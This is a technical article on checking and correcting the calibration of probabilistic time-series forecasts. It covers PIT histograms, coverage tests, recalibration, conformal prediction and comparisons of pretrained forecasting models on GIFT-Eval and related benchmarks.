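Training does not guarantee that a network's forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. The output distribution may have the wrong shape, the network may have overfitted its training data, or the series may have changed since training. Forecasters check for a mismatch by comparing the forecasts with outcomes from a later period not used in training.

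### Testing on later data

The check has four steps:

1. Hold out the latest part of each series and forecast it from several dates in turn, using only the data available on each date. A random split would let the network learn from weeks that come after the ones it forecasts.
2. For each quantile level and each horizon, compute the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile. At level 0.9, it should be close to 90%.
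3. Draw a histogram of the values u = F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome. Statisticians call u the probability integral transform, or PIT.
4. Among the models that pass these tests, prefer the one with the narrowest intervals.

If a continuous forecast is correct, u is at or below τ with probability τ, so the histogram is flat. If the forecast and the outcomes are Gaussian with the same mean, but the forecast has half the true standard deviation, the lowest and highest tenths of the histogram each hold 26% of the outcomes instead of 10%, which gives a U shape. With twice the true standard deviation, they each hold only 0.5%, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. A histogram that rises to the right means the forecasts are too low.

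Counts need an extra step because their cumulative distribution function, F, jumps. If the shop sells 7 Christmas ornaments and F rises from 0.45 to 0.75 at 7, the forecaster draws u at random between 0.45 and 0.75. If a model outputs only the nine deciles, the forecaster can plot a histogram with ten bars, which show the shares of outcomes below the lowest decile, between neighbouring deciles and above the highest.

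Chance also affects the measured coverage. If 170 of 200 outcomes fall inside a 90% interval, the measured coverage is 85%. If the interval is correct and the outcomes are independent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The measured coverage is about 2.4 standard errors below 90%, which would rarely happen by chance.

But outcomes from overlapping forecast windows are not independent. A seven-day-ahead forecast made on Monday and another made on Tuesday share six days, so one unexpected event can make both miss. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, notes that errors in h-step-ahead forecasts are often correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. Forecasts for different days within one window also tend to miss together. If the 200 outcomes come from ten windows of 20 days, and misses within a window have a correlation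 of 0.3, they carry as much information as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 30, independent outcomes. The standard error is then 5.5 points, so a coverage of 85% would not be unusual. To get a realistic standard error, the forecaster can resample whole series, or long blocks of a single series, and measure how much the coverage varies.

A low quantile loss or CRPS cannot replace this check, because both also reward accurate and narrow forecasts. The probabilistic calibration error measures calibration separately. It is the mean absolute difference between the quantile level and the share of outcomes at or below the quantile, usually over the levels 0.1 to 0.9. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the classical model ARIMA had the lowest quantile loss on blood glucose data, at 56.3 against 56.6 for the pretrained model TiRex, but its calibration error was 14 percentage points, compared with 3 for TiRex.

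### Fourteen pretrained models

The result also depends on which forecasts go into each average. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* ran 14 pretrained models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval without retraining them. It computed the calibration error in three ways:

- **The pooled error** combines all horizons before comparing coverage with the level.
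- **The per-horizon error** makes the comparison at each horizon separately, then averages the sizes of the errors.
- **The value-conditioned error** also separates forecasts by the predicted value. If a model's 0.9 quantile is 500 units on some days and 50 on others, 90% of outcomes should be at or below it on both kinds of day.

Pooling hides errors because they can cancel. If 95% of outcomes are at or below the 0.9 quantile one day ahead and 85% two days ahead, the pooled coverage is 90%, but each day is off by 5 percentage points. Errors can also cancel between high and low forecasts. The pooled error is therefore never larger than the per-horizon error, which is never larger than the value-conditioned error.

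The table gives the average errors in percentage points:

| Model | Output | Pooled | Per horizon | Value-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Small | Mixture | 5.3 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| Moirai-Base | Mixture | 5.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Moirai-Large | Mixture | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| Moirai-MoE-Small | Mixture | 5.2 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| Moirai-MoE-Base | Mixture | 5.3 | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-T5-Small | Bins | 10.4 | 12.5 | 15.2 |
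| Chronos-T5-Base | Bins | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Small | Quantiles | 5.2 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Sundial | Flow matching | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

Across the models, the per-horizon error was on average 40% larger than the pooled error. Part of the increase is noise, since coverage at a single horizon fluctuates even for a perfect model. The researchers compared each increase with what noise alone would produce. Coverage differed significantly between horizons for 82% of the model-dataset pairs and depended significantly on the predicted value for 65%. Chance alone would produce a significant result in about 5% of pairs. The value-conditioned error was on average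 3.5 points larger than the per-horizon error, or about 1.6 points larger after subtracting the estimated noise.

Models with mixture or quantile heads were the best calibrated. As a group, the mixture models had slightly lower pooled and per-horizon errors, while the quantile models had a slightly lower value-conditioned error. Binned models came third on average, but TabPFN-TS was close to the leaders and Chronos-T5 was far behind, so binning itself is probably not the cause of the poorer calibration.

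Sundial was the worst calibrated, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes. If the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, its intervals would be about 41% as wide as they should be. Raising the number of sample paths from 100 to 500 changed its errors by less than 0.2 points. The cause may be too few flow-matching steps, which narrow the distribution however many paths a user draws. Sundial was the only generative model in the study, so its results are little evidence about flow matching in general.

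Individual datasets show how large the hidden errors can be. On hourly traffic speeds, Moirai-Small had a pooled error of only 0.8 points, but its coverage rose and fell with the hour of the day, with errors of up to 38 points that cancelled out over the 48-hour horizon. Among the same model's highest forecasts of air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below the 0.1 quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 0.9 quantile. In both cases, the forecasts tended to be more extreme than the outcomes. A retailer whose model has this fault would overstock for predicted peaks and understock for predicted lulls.

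The study estimates the value-conditioned error by fitting a curve of coverage against the predicted value. The curve can only rise, so the method can miss faults in which coverage falls as the predicted value rises.

Exact zeros can make a good forecast look wrong. At night, a perfect forecast of solar power has every quantile at zero, so all outcomes are at or below every quantile and coverage is 100% at every level. Forecasts for slow-selling products have the same problem. The randomised PIT avoids this if the model outputs a full distribution.

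The errors also grow with the horizon. On the 21 configurations with tasks of all three lengths, the per-horizon error rose from 7.3 points for short tasks (49 steps on average) to 14.4 for long ones (737 steps). At the 0.01 quantile, Chronos-2 was off by only 1 point, but that is as large as the level itself. Chronos-T5-Small was off by 13 points, so about one outcome in seven fell below a value that only one in a hundred should fall below.

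### A more favourable verdict

*Beyond Accuracy*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, concludes that pretrained models are well calibrated. It tested Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex and YingLong on six datasets. Their pooled errors were mostly near or below 5 points, except on monthly patent counts, where they ranged from 15 to 26. The two studies agree fairly well on the pooled error. *Beyond Accuracy* reaches a more favourable conclusion because it relies mainly on that measure and tests only models with quantile heads, which leaves out Chronos-T5 and Sundial.

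The comparison with classical models is less convincing. ARIMA should be almost perfect on artificial Gaussian noise, but its intervals were twice as wide as they needed to be, which suggests a fault in the setup rather than a weakness of ARIMA. In Sabashvili's tests on monthly sales, the Gaussian intervals of an automatic ARIMA reached their 90% coverage target.

In the most useful experiment in *Beyond Accuracy*, the researchers froze each pretrained backbone and trained new heads on the same data, so that only the head varied. Quantile, Student's t and mixture heads were about equally well calibrated, while Gaussian heads gave intervals that were too wide. Heavy-tailed errors would explain the excess width, because a Gaussian fitted to such errors has central intervals that are too wide, and the test covered only intervals of up to 80%.

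The same researchers forecast 256 steps by feeding blocks of forecasts back into the models. Every version gave intervals that were too narrow, and shorter blocks made this worse. Continuing 100 random paths worked better than continuing one path for each quantile, but the intervals were still too narrow, perhaps because the draws within each block were independent. TiRex and YingLong, which forecast all 256 steps without feedback, tended to be better calibrated.

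### Relabelling the quantile levels

A forecaster can correct a consistent error without retraining the network. If 82% of past outcomes were at or below the 0.9 quantile and 90% were at or below the 0.95 quantile, a shop that wants the 0.9 quantile should use the one labelled 0.95. More generally, let p(t) be the share of past outcomes at or below the quantile at level t. The corrected quantile function is

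q_new(τ) = q(g(τ)), where g(τ) is the level t at which p(t) = τ

Isotonic regression estimates p with a curve that never falls, which keeps the corrected quantiles in order. On daily traffic speeds, for example, Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered only 77% of outcomes. Using the quantiles at levels 0.021 and 0.975 instead of 0.05 and 0.95 raised coverage to 91%.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* fitted such maps on the earliest 20% of forecasts and tested them on the rest, across 42 dataset configurations. Isotonic regression cut the pooled error by 37%, the per-horizon error by 19% and the value-conditioned error by 15%. The pooled error fell most for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM, by 51–62%, and fell by 9–24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models. The per-horizon error fell in only 62% of model-dataset pairs, so the gain is worth confirming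 on later data.

When the researchers instead drew the calibration forecasts at random from the whole period, the pooled error fell by 67%. Change over time therefore probably causes much of the error that remains under the realistic split.

A recalibration map also needs data at the levels where the forecaster will use it. When the researchers fitted isotonic regression only on levels 0.1 to 0.9, the error at level 0.99 doubled from 5.3 to 10.6 points. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, reduced the error to 2.7 points.

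### Why one map cannot fix every horizon

At a given level τ, let r_h be the coverage h steps ahead minus τ. Add up the positive errors over all horizons to get S⁺, and the sizes of the negative errors to get S⁻. A global map replaces τ with the same level t at every horizon, which leaves two cases:

- If t is above τ, coverage rises or stays the same at every horizon. The horizons with too much coverage still have a total error of at least S⁺.
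- If t is below τ, coverage falls or stays the same. The horizons with too little coverage still have a total error of at least S⁻.

With any map, including one that leaves τ unchanged, the total error is therefore at least the smaller of S⁺ and S⁻. The error that pooling hides is exactly twice this amount:

Σ|r_h| − |Σ r_h| = S⁺ + S⁻ − |S⁺ − S⁻| = 2 · min(S⁺, S⁻)

Averaging over horizons and levels shows that the per-horizon error after recalibration is at least half the original gap between the per-horizon and pooled errors. In the example with 95% and 85% coverage, the gap is 5 points, so an error of at least 2.5 points remains. For Moirai-Small on hourly traffic speeds, recalibration raised the per-horizon error from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

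Separate maps for each horizon or hour of the day can correct such errors, but each map has less data. With 50 independent past forecasts per horizon, the measured coverage of a correct 0.9 quantile has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so it may be better to group similar hours. Errors that depend on the predicted value need a map that uses that value as an input.

### Conformal prediction

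Conformal prediction uses past errors to build intervals around the output of any forecaster, including one that gives a single number. The split version works as follows:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and keep another part for calibration.
2. Give each calibration forecast a score. For a point forecast ŷ, the score is |y − ŷ|. For an interval from l to u, it is max(l − y, y − u), which is negative if the outcome lies inside.
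3. Sort the n scores. For 90% coverage, take the score c at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Forecast the interval from ŷ − c to ŷ + c, or from l − c to u + c.

With 99 calibration scores, c is the 90th smallest. If c is 5, an interval from 80 to 120 widens to 75 to 125. A negative c narrows the interval.

The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being at most the 90th smallest of the other 99. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, although a poor model produces wide intervals. Coverage is guaranteed only on average over all forecasts, so it may still be much lower in promotion weeks than in ordinary ones.

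Time series are usually not exchangeable. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a website whose traffic triples after a viral video, so errors from earlier months are useless as a guide. They prove that coverage falls only slightly short of the target if the distribution is stable and dependence on past values fades quickly. The proof offers little protection against drift, which is the more serious problem.

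A forecast over several steps also needs a separate c for each horizon, since errors usually grow with the horizon. Sabashvili tested this approach with ARIMA forecasts of more than 3,000 monthly sales series up to 12 months ahead. The approach met the 90% target and had the best interval score, ahead of ARIMA's own Gaussian intervals. EnbPI and SPCI, which are more elaborate, fell short of the target at their default settings. EnbPI collects errors from an ensemble of models trained on resampled data, and SPCI predicts the next error's quantiles from recent errors.

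A short series leaves little data to hold back for calibration. A pretrained model needs no training on the series, only enough history to forecast from. With 66 months of data, a pretrained model that uses 32 months of history leaves 34 for calibration, whereas training a model on 80% of the series leaves only 13. With 13 scores, c for a 90% interval is the largest score, so one unusual month sets the width. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models with statistical models and boosted trees on four datasets in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*. When data were scarce, the pretrained models had more reliable conformal intervals, which the researchers attribute to both better accuracy and more calibration data.

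### Adapting to drift

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after each outcome. Let α be the target miss rate, α_t the rate the method currently uses to choose the interval, and err_t equal to 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The changes cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss.

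This method has a guarantee that holds for any series. If α_t falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide, so the next outcome cannot be a miss and α_t rises again. If α_t exceeds 1, the interval is empty and α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since α_t changes by γ times the difference between the target and the actual misses, adding up the updates over T steps gives

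|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a starting rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this bound takes 9,050 steps to fall to 2 percentage points, or 174 years of weekly sales. With γ = 0.05, it takes 950 steps, but the interval widths fluctuate more. The bound also permits infinitely wide intervals, so the user should monitor their width. For forecasts several steps ahead, each correction must wait until the outcome is known.

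In practice, coverage can settle much sooner than the bound implies. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over 500-day periods. The adaptive method kept coverage close to 90% for all of them. With a fixed α, coverage moved far from 90% for several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

Later methods try to react faster or more locally. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adapts to changes in the size of the drift and bounds coverage over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) reports 90.5% coverage on artificial data with a sudden change, and its intervals are at least 25% narrower than those of the standard adaptive method paired with four other regression models. Because a single error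 quantile may suit a particular moment poorly, *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) retrieves evidence about errors relevant to the current forecast and then applies a conformal correction.

### Uncertainty about the weights

The distribution from an output head leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights. Other weights might fit the training data about as well and give different forecasts, especially for a new product or an unusual price. In the Bayesian predictive distribution of Tyralis and Papacharalampous, each set of weights θ counts in proportion to its probability given the data:

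p(y | data) = ∫ p(y | θ) · p(θ | data) dθ

This integral is rarely feasible for a large network. An ensemble is a rough substitute: the modeller trains several networks with different random starting weights or resampled data, and gives each an equal share of the final distribution. If network m predicts mean μ_m and variance σ_m², then

total variance = average of σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

The second term measures how much the networks' predicted means differ. For example, five networks might predict Gaussian distributions for sales with means of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, each with a standard deviation of 10. The total variance is 100 + 50 = 150, so the standard deviation is 12.2, and the 0.9 quantile of the combined distribution is 115.8. Averaging the five 0.9 quantiles instead gives 112.8, the same as for a single network centred on 100, so the differences between the means don't widen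 the forecast. Pooling sample paths from all the networks or averaging their cumulative distribution functions preserves the extra width.

Disagreement between networks cannot replace the head's estimate of the noise. When a network outputs a single number, Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to produce varying forecasts, captures only uncertainty about the weights. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) reported 15.6% coverage for Monte Carlo dropout at a 90% target, compared with 91.4% for the paper's conformal method, whose intervals were about 16 times as long.

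Ensembles can also be too wide, because mixing forecasts that are already calibrated adds unnecessary spread. Networks trained on the same data can also all be wrong in the same way after a sudden change. The coverage check should therefore come after the forecasts are combined.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped PIT histogram | Overfitted variance, a Poisson head on overdispersed counts, or too few sampling steps | Correct the head or sampler, then relabel the levels |
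| Hump in the middle of the PIT histogram | Forecasts too wide, for example after mixing calibrated models | Relabel the levels or apply a conformal correction |
| Sloping PIT histogram | Forecasts consistently too high or too low | Retrain on recent data, or correct each quantile level separately |
| Inner intervals too wide, outer ones too narrow | Tails too thin, often from a Gaussian head | Use a Student's t, mixture or quantile head |
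| Good pooled coverage, poor coverage at some horizons or hours | Errors that cancel in the average | Fit separate maps for groups of horizons or hours |
| Too many outcomes below the lower quantile when forecasts are high | Forecasts too extreme | Recalibrate according to the predicted value |
| Intervals shrink after the first block of a long forecast | Median forecasts fed back as observations | Continue sample paths, or forecast all steps at once |
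| Coverage falls over time | Drift | Retrain, and use adaptive conformal prediction |
| Coverage too high on series with many zeros | Quantiles exactly at zero | Use the randomised PIT before changing the model |
| Intervals too narrow for new products or short series | Uncertainty about the weights | Combine several networks, then check coverage again |

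## Choosing among the routes: what comparisons show

Few published comparisons test all three routes on the same data. A 2019 benchmark compares predicting distribution parameters with predicting quantiles, and a 2020 benchmark compares predicting distribution parameters with a state space hybrid. Most of the later evidence comes from pretrained models, nearly all of which now output quantiles.

### Two early benchmarks

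Alexandrov and colleagues tested the forecasters in their GluonTS library on 11 public datasets. They ran each method ten times, trained the networks for 5,000 updates and used the same settings on every dataset. DeepAR represents the first route, and CNN-QR, the library's version of MQ-CNN, represents the second. The table gives their average CRPS.

| Dataset | DeepAR | CNN-QR |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 returns | 0.837 | 0.907 |
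| Electricity, hourly | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Traffic, hourly | 0.127 | 0.186 |
| M4, hourly | 0.034 | 0.065 |
| M4, daily | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| M4, weekly | 0.072 | 0.056 |
| M4, monthly | 0.135 | 0.126 |
| M4, quarterly | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| M4, yearly | 0.120 | 0.121 |
| Car parts, monthly | 0.972 | 0.901 |
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.292 | 0.314 |

DeepAR had 20% to 48% lower error than CNN-QR on the three hourly datasets, while CNN-QR did better on car parts and on the daily, weekly and monthly M4 series. The two models differ in more than their output heads. The library's DeepAR also receives earlier values as extra inputs, such as those from one day and one week before, which probably helps most on hourly data. The car parts result is weak evidence about count distributions, because DeepAR presumably used a continuous distribution there. Its settings were the same for all datasets, including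 stock returns, which can be negative.

On monthly and quarterly M4 series, automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing beat both networks. Alexandrov and colleagues conclude that no method dominates. Their table leaves out Deep State Space Models, although the library includes them.

Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*, did test that hybrid. They used 1,725 days of sales from 6,032 shops on an e-commerce site to forecast ten separate weeks. They tried 72 settings each for DeepAR and Deep State Space Models, and report the best average score on each measure. Their quantile loss is the mean of the normalised losses at levels 0.1 and 0.9.

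| Model | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute percentage error | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 72.2 | 26.7% | – |
| Linear regression | 73.2 | 30.0% | – |
| DeepAR | 76.7 | 28.4% | 0.132 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 79.1 | 31.8% | 0.165 |
| Deep State Space | 79.1 | 31.4% | 0.152 |
| Prophet | 82.2 | 41.5% | 0.194 |

DeepAR's quantile loss was 13% lower than the hybrid's. Jung and colleagues attribute the hybrid's weaker result to its inputs. Its network sets the parameters from covariates alone, and these did not include a shop's promotions or sales trend. The hybrid still did much better with a prescribed level, trend and weekly pattern than when it learned all its matrices freely.

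The "worrying" result is that a plain feed-forward network gave better point forecasts than any of the probabilistic models. According to the paper's discussion, linear regression did too, but DeepAR had the lower percentage error. The squared errors varied more between test weeks than between models. None of this counts against using DeepAR to set stock levels, because the two simple models don't output quantiles. The researchers excluded every shop that had a day without sales after the start of 2019, so their data cannot show which route suits slow-selling products.

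In 2026, Besher and colleagues compared an LSTM with a quantile head, DeepAR, several generative models and three pretrained models. Google's pretrained TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest CRPS on a monthly series of airline passengers, and its intervals covered 11 of the 12 test months. On Covid-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces, a network that turns random noise into samples had the lowest average CRPS, but Chronos-2 had the best average rank across the provinces. The researchers treat these results as illustrations, not as a ranking, because they used only one training run and one forecast date per dataset.

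### How pretrained models moved to quantiles

| Output | Pretrained models |
|---|---|
| One standard distribution | Lag-Llama (2023) |
| Mixture | Moirai 1.0 and Moirai-MoE (2024), Toto 1.0 (2025) |
| Bins | Chronos-T5 and TabPFN-TS (2024) |
| Samples from flow matching | Sundial (2025), PathFM (2026) |
| Quantiles at fixed levels | Chronos-Bolt (2024); TiRex, TimesFM 2.5, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 (2025); PatchTST-FM, Toto 2.0 and Falcon-X (2026) |
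| Quantiles at any level | Aurora-X (2026) |

*Moirai-MoE* (October 2024) still trained a mixture on the log-likelihood. Since then, quantiles have become the usual choice, even in models that differ in most other ways. For example, *Falcon-X* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new way to share information between series but uses an ordinary quantile head.

None of these pretrained models sets the parameters of a state space or factor model. A likely reason is that such a hybrid needs a structure specified in advance, such as a weekly season, whereas a pretrained model must handle series whose structure is unknown.

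Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, has explained why it switched away from the mixture of Student's t distributions that Toto 1.0 output. Khwaja and colleagues report that the mixture worked well at the original size of 151 million parameters, but in larger models trained on more varied data, the output head became numerically unstable when the network's internal values were large. It also diverged when predictions approached zero, which they attribute to a variance term. Monitoring data such as error rates probably stay at or near zero for long periods, and a density can form an ever narrower spike there.

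Toto 2.0 instead outputs nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, and sorts them when it forecasts. The quantile loss has a bounded gradient, so a tiny variance can no longer make the gradient explode.

The new loss also led to a new optimiser. Toto 1.0 used AdamW, a common version of Adam. Khwaja and colleagues consider AdamW a poor match for gradients that do not grow with the error. The alternative Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole and gives the update about the same strength in every direction. Some rows of the update can still be much larger than others, so a few neurons dominate it. Toto 2.0 uses NorMuon, a version of Muon that corrects this by dividing each row by a running average of its size. AdamW still trains the input and output layers, including the quantile head.

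The researchers observed the instability, but they inferred why NorMuon suits the quantile loss, and they call their explanation only one possibility. Nine quantiles together do give some information about the size of an error, since their gradients add up to −4.5 if the outcome is above all nine but only −1.5 if it is above just the lowest six.

Toto 2.0 is clearly better than Toto 1.0, but the output head is not the only change. The largest versions also trained on more than twice as much data, with shorter patches and a different treatment of extreme values. A quantile head does not guarantee that larger models forecast better. Toto 2.0 generally improved as it grew from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Moirai 2.0 also outputs nine quantiles, but its relative CRPS worsened from 0.516 at 11 million parameters to 0.530 at 305 million.

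Toto 2.0 is fast because it forecasts in a single pass, which a model can also do without quantiles. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca et al., 2026) explains that Moirai 1.0 already forecast its whole horizon at once with a mixture head.

### Separating the head from everything else

In *Moirai 2.0*, Liu, Aksu and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of the switch by changing Moirai 1.0 step by step. The table gives two scores on GIFT-Eval, both relative to a seasonal naive forecast. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, measures the error of the median forecast.

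| Change | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0, small version | 0.946 | 0.650 |
| New backbone | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| New training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Quantile loss and head instead of log loss and mixture | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| Several quantiles carried forward in long forecasts | 0.736 | 0.533 |
| Masking, several patches per pass and a deeper output layer | 0.728 | 0.516 |

Switching to quantiles lowered the MASE by 12% and the CRPS by 5%. The switch accounts for about a fifth of the total CRPS improvement, the new training data for half, and the backbone for 2%. The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes most of the gains to the backbone and the decoding method.

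It makes sense that the median improved most, because the quantile loss at level 0.5 is half the absolute error, so the new network trains directly on what MASE measures. Sampling noise explains little of the gain. Moirai 1.0 typically estimates its median from 100 draws, which for a Gaussian raises the expected absolute error by less than 1%.

The decoding method in the fifth row is a compromise between feeding back the median and continuing many sample paths. The model continues the forecast separately from each of its nine quantiles, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 values for the next step, and reduces these to nine new quantiles. This improves the CRPS but leaves out the tails in every round. For a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of 10, the 0.9 quantile computed from the 81 values after two steps is 13.7 above the current value, when it should be 18.1, even if every one-step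 forecast is perfect. Moirai 2.0 forecasts many steps per round, so this happens fewer times. Even so, this method did worse than random sample paths in the long forecasts of *Beyond Accuracy*.

The same paper's frozen-backbone experiment better isolates the effect of the head, and only the Gaussian head stood out as worse. All five backbones were originally trained with quantile heads, so any bias in their summaries should have favoured quantile heads. He and Zhang tested no quantile head, but their mixture also beat a single Gaussian. Together, these tests suggest that avoiding a badly shaped distribution matters more than choosing between quantiles and a flexible distribution.

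Training choices can matter as much as the head. Wen and colleagues kept a quantile head in PatchTST-FM and varied other choices. Hiding eight neighbouring patches at a time during training, instead of scattered single patches, lowered the relative CRPS from 0.514 to 0.480. Lengthening the history from 2,048 to 8,192 values lowered it from 0.500 to 0.480. These gains of 7% and 4% are similar to the 5% from changing the loss and head in Moirai 2.0. A difference of that size between two finished models is therefore almost no evidence about which head is better.

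### What GIFT-Eval measures

*GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced the benchmark that most developers of pretrained models now report. It has 97 tasks from 23 base datasets in seven domains. *t0* (2026) sets out how it computes its "CRPS" for each task:

score = (1/9) · Σ_τ [ 2 · Σ ρ_τ(y, q(τ)) / Σ |y| ], for τ = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9

The inner sums run over all series and time steps in the task. The benchmark divides each score by that of a seasonal naive forecast and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the tasks. *Zeus* (2026) calls the same approximation the mean weighted quantile loss, which is a more accurate name.

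Moirai 2.0 and Toto 2.0 train on these nine levels, so their training loss is the same as the benchmark score apart from the scaling of the series. Models that train on a log-likelihood have a different objective, which gives quantile heads an advantage. The advantage is legitimate because the correct distribution still has the lowest expected score. It does not decide every comparison, since Moirai 1.0, which uses a mixture head, had the lowest score on quarterly and yearly series in the benchmark's first results.

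The score does not measure the tails beyond the outermost levels. Two forecasts that agree on all nine quantiles get the same score even if one puts the 0.99 quantile at 133 and the other at 207. A full CRPS would not help much, since the levels below 0.1 and above 0.9 contribute only 7% of it for a correct Gaussian forecast. Someone who stocks critical spare parts needs to compare forecasts by their quantile loss at level 0.99.

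The score also evaluates each time step separately, so shuffling the values at each step among the sample paths would not change it. A high rank on GIFT-Eval is therefore no evidence that a model can forecast weekly totals or daily peaks.

Few of the benchmark's series have covariates, and *t0* uses none of them. The ranking therefore barely measures how well a model uses covariates such as prices and planned promotions. Chronos-2 accepts covariates, but Moirai 2.0 does not.

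### Standings in late 2026

In June 2026, the largest Toto 2.0 model led the pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, with an average rank of 20.3 on the score, compared with 23.1 for PatchTST-FM, 23.5 for Chronos-2 and 35.1 for Toto 1.0. By September, Aurora-X and TiRex-2 were also near the top, with relative scores 0.0004 apart.

Differences this small are not reliable. Wen and colleagues resampled the tasks and could not distinguish PatchTST-FM's performance from that of Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 or Timer-S1, another large pretrained model. Developers also tune their models to the benchmark. Toto 2.0's base models were trained on no public data, but Khwaja and colleagues chose the training mixture and other settings based on how well the resulting models scored on GIFT-Eval's validation data. One version of PatchTST-FM was trained on data that overlap with 23 of the 97 tasks.

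A newer benchmark, TIME, reduces the risk of overlap by using 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks rarely or never included. The first score in the table comes from Khwaja and colleagues, and the rest come from Wen and colleagues.

| Model | Output | Relative CRPS on TIME |
|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion parameters | Quantiles | 0.532 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 0.549 |
| PatchTST-FM, two training sets | Quantiles | 0.549 and 0.556 |
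| TimesFM 2.5 | Quantiles | 0.559 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.565 |
| Toto 1.0 | Mixture | 0.576 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Quantiles | 0.580 |

The leading models all output quantiles, but they are also newer than Toto 1.0 or trained on different data. Toto 1.0, which outputs a mixture distribution, did about as well as Moirai 2.0.

Users can combine several models instead of choosing one. On GIFT-Eval, an ensemble of ten pretrained models by Khwaja and colleagues ranked above every individual model. Its weights, learned from the benchmark's training data, were 39% for the five sizes of Toto 2.0 combined and 32% for Chronos-2. Users can also fine-tune a model, which Laglil and colleagues found consistently improved accuracy on their datasets.

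### Where hybrids may still win

The best results for hybrids come from tests with short histories or missing data. Deep State Space Models beat DeepAR when given only two weeks of hourly electricity use, and normalising Kalman filters still forecast well with 90% of the electricity data missing. Neither experiment included a pretrained model, so they don't show that a hybrid would be the best choice today.

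Pretrained models have made missing data a weaker reason to choose another method. Moirai 2.0 receives a flag marking each value as present or missing, and it is trained with half of its input patches hidden. It is less clear whether the same holds for short histories. Pretrained models need no training on the user's series, but two weeks of hourly data contain only 336 values, and PatchTST-FM kept improving as its history grew to thousands of values.

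The case for a hybrid is strongest when the structure of a series is known. Khwaja and colleagues tested Toto 2.0 on sums of regular waves, and even the largest model lost some of the pattern over 8,192 steps. They expect a properly fitted seasonal model to continue such a pattern cleanly. They also credit classical methods with intervals that widen correctly over the horizon, as long as the model's assumptions hold. The shop data of Jung and colleagues, however, show that a prescribed weekly pattern is not enough when sales depend mainly on events missing from the covariates.

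### Matching the route to the need

Besher and colleagues advise choosing a method by the output the decision requires, then checking its assumptions and the computing budget. In the table, the first route includes mixtures, bins and samplers as well as standard distributions. "Untested" means that the route has not been tested directly for that need.

| Need | Distribution parameters | Quantiles | State space and factor hybrids |
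|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | A negative binomial cut the error on car parts by 17%, but fitted Wikipedia page views badly | Need no distribution family; CNN-QR beat a probably continuous DeepAR on car parts | Gaussian version had mixed results on car parts; the count version of Deep Factors is untested on real data |
| Extreme quantiles | A Tweedie head beat a negative binomial at level 0.99 on five sales datasets | Only as good as the outermost trained levels; GIFT-Eval stops at 0.9 | Gaussian tails unless the model adds a flow; untested at level 0.99 |
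| Totals over time | DeepAR's sample paths gave better nine-week totals than shuffled ones | Need a copula, which clearly improved path scores for Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 | State space models supply the joint distribution; accuracy of totals untested |
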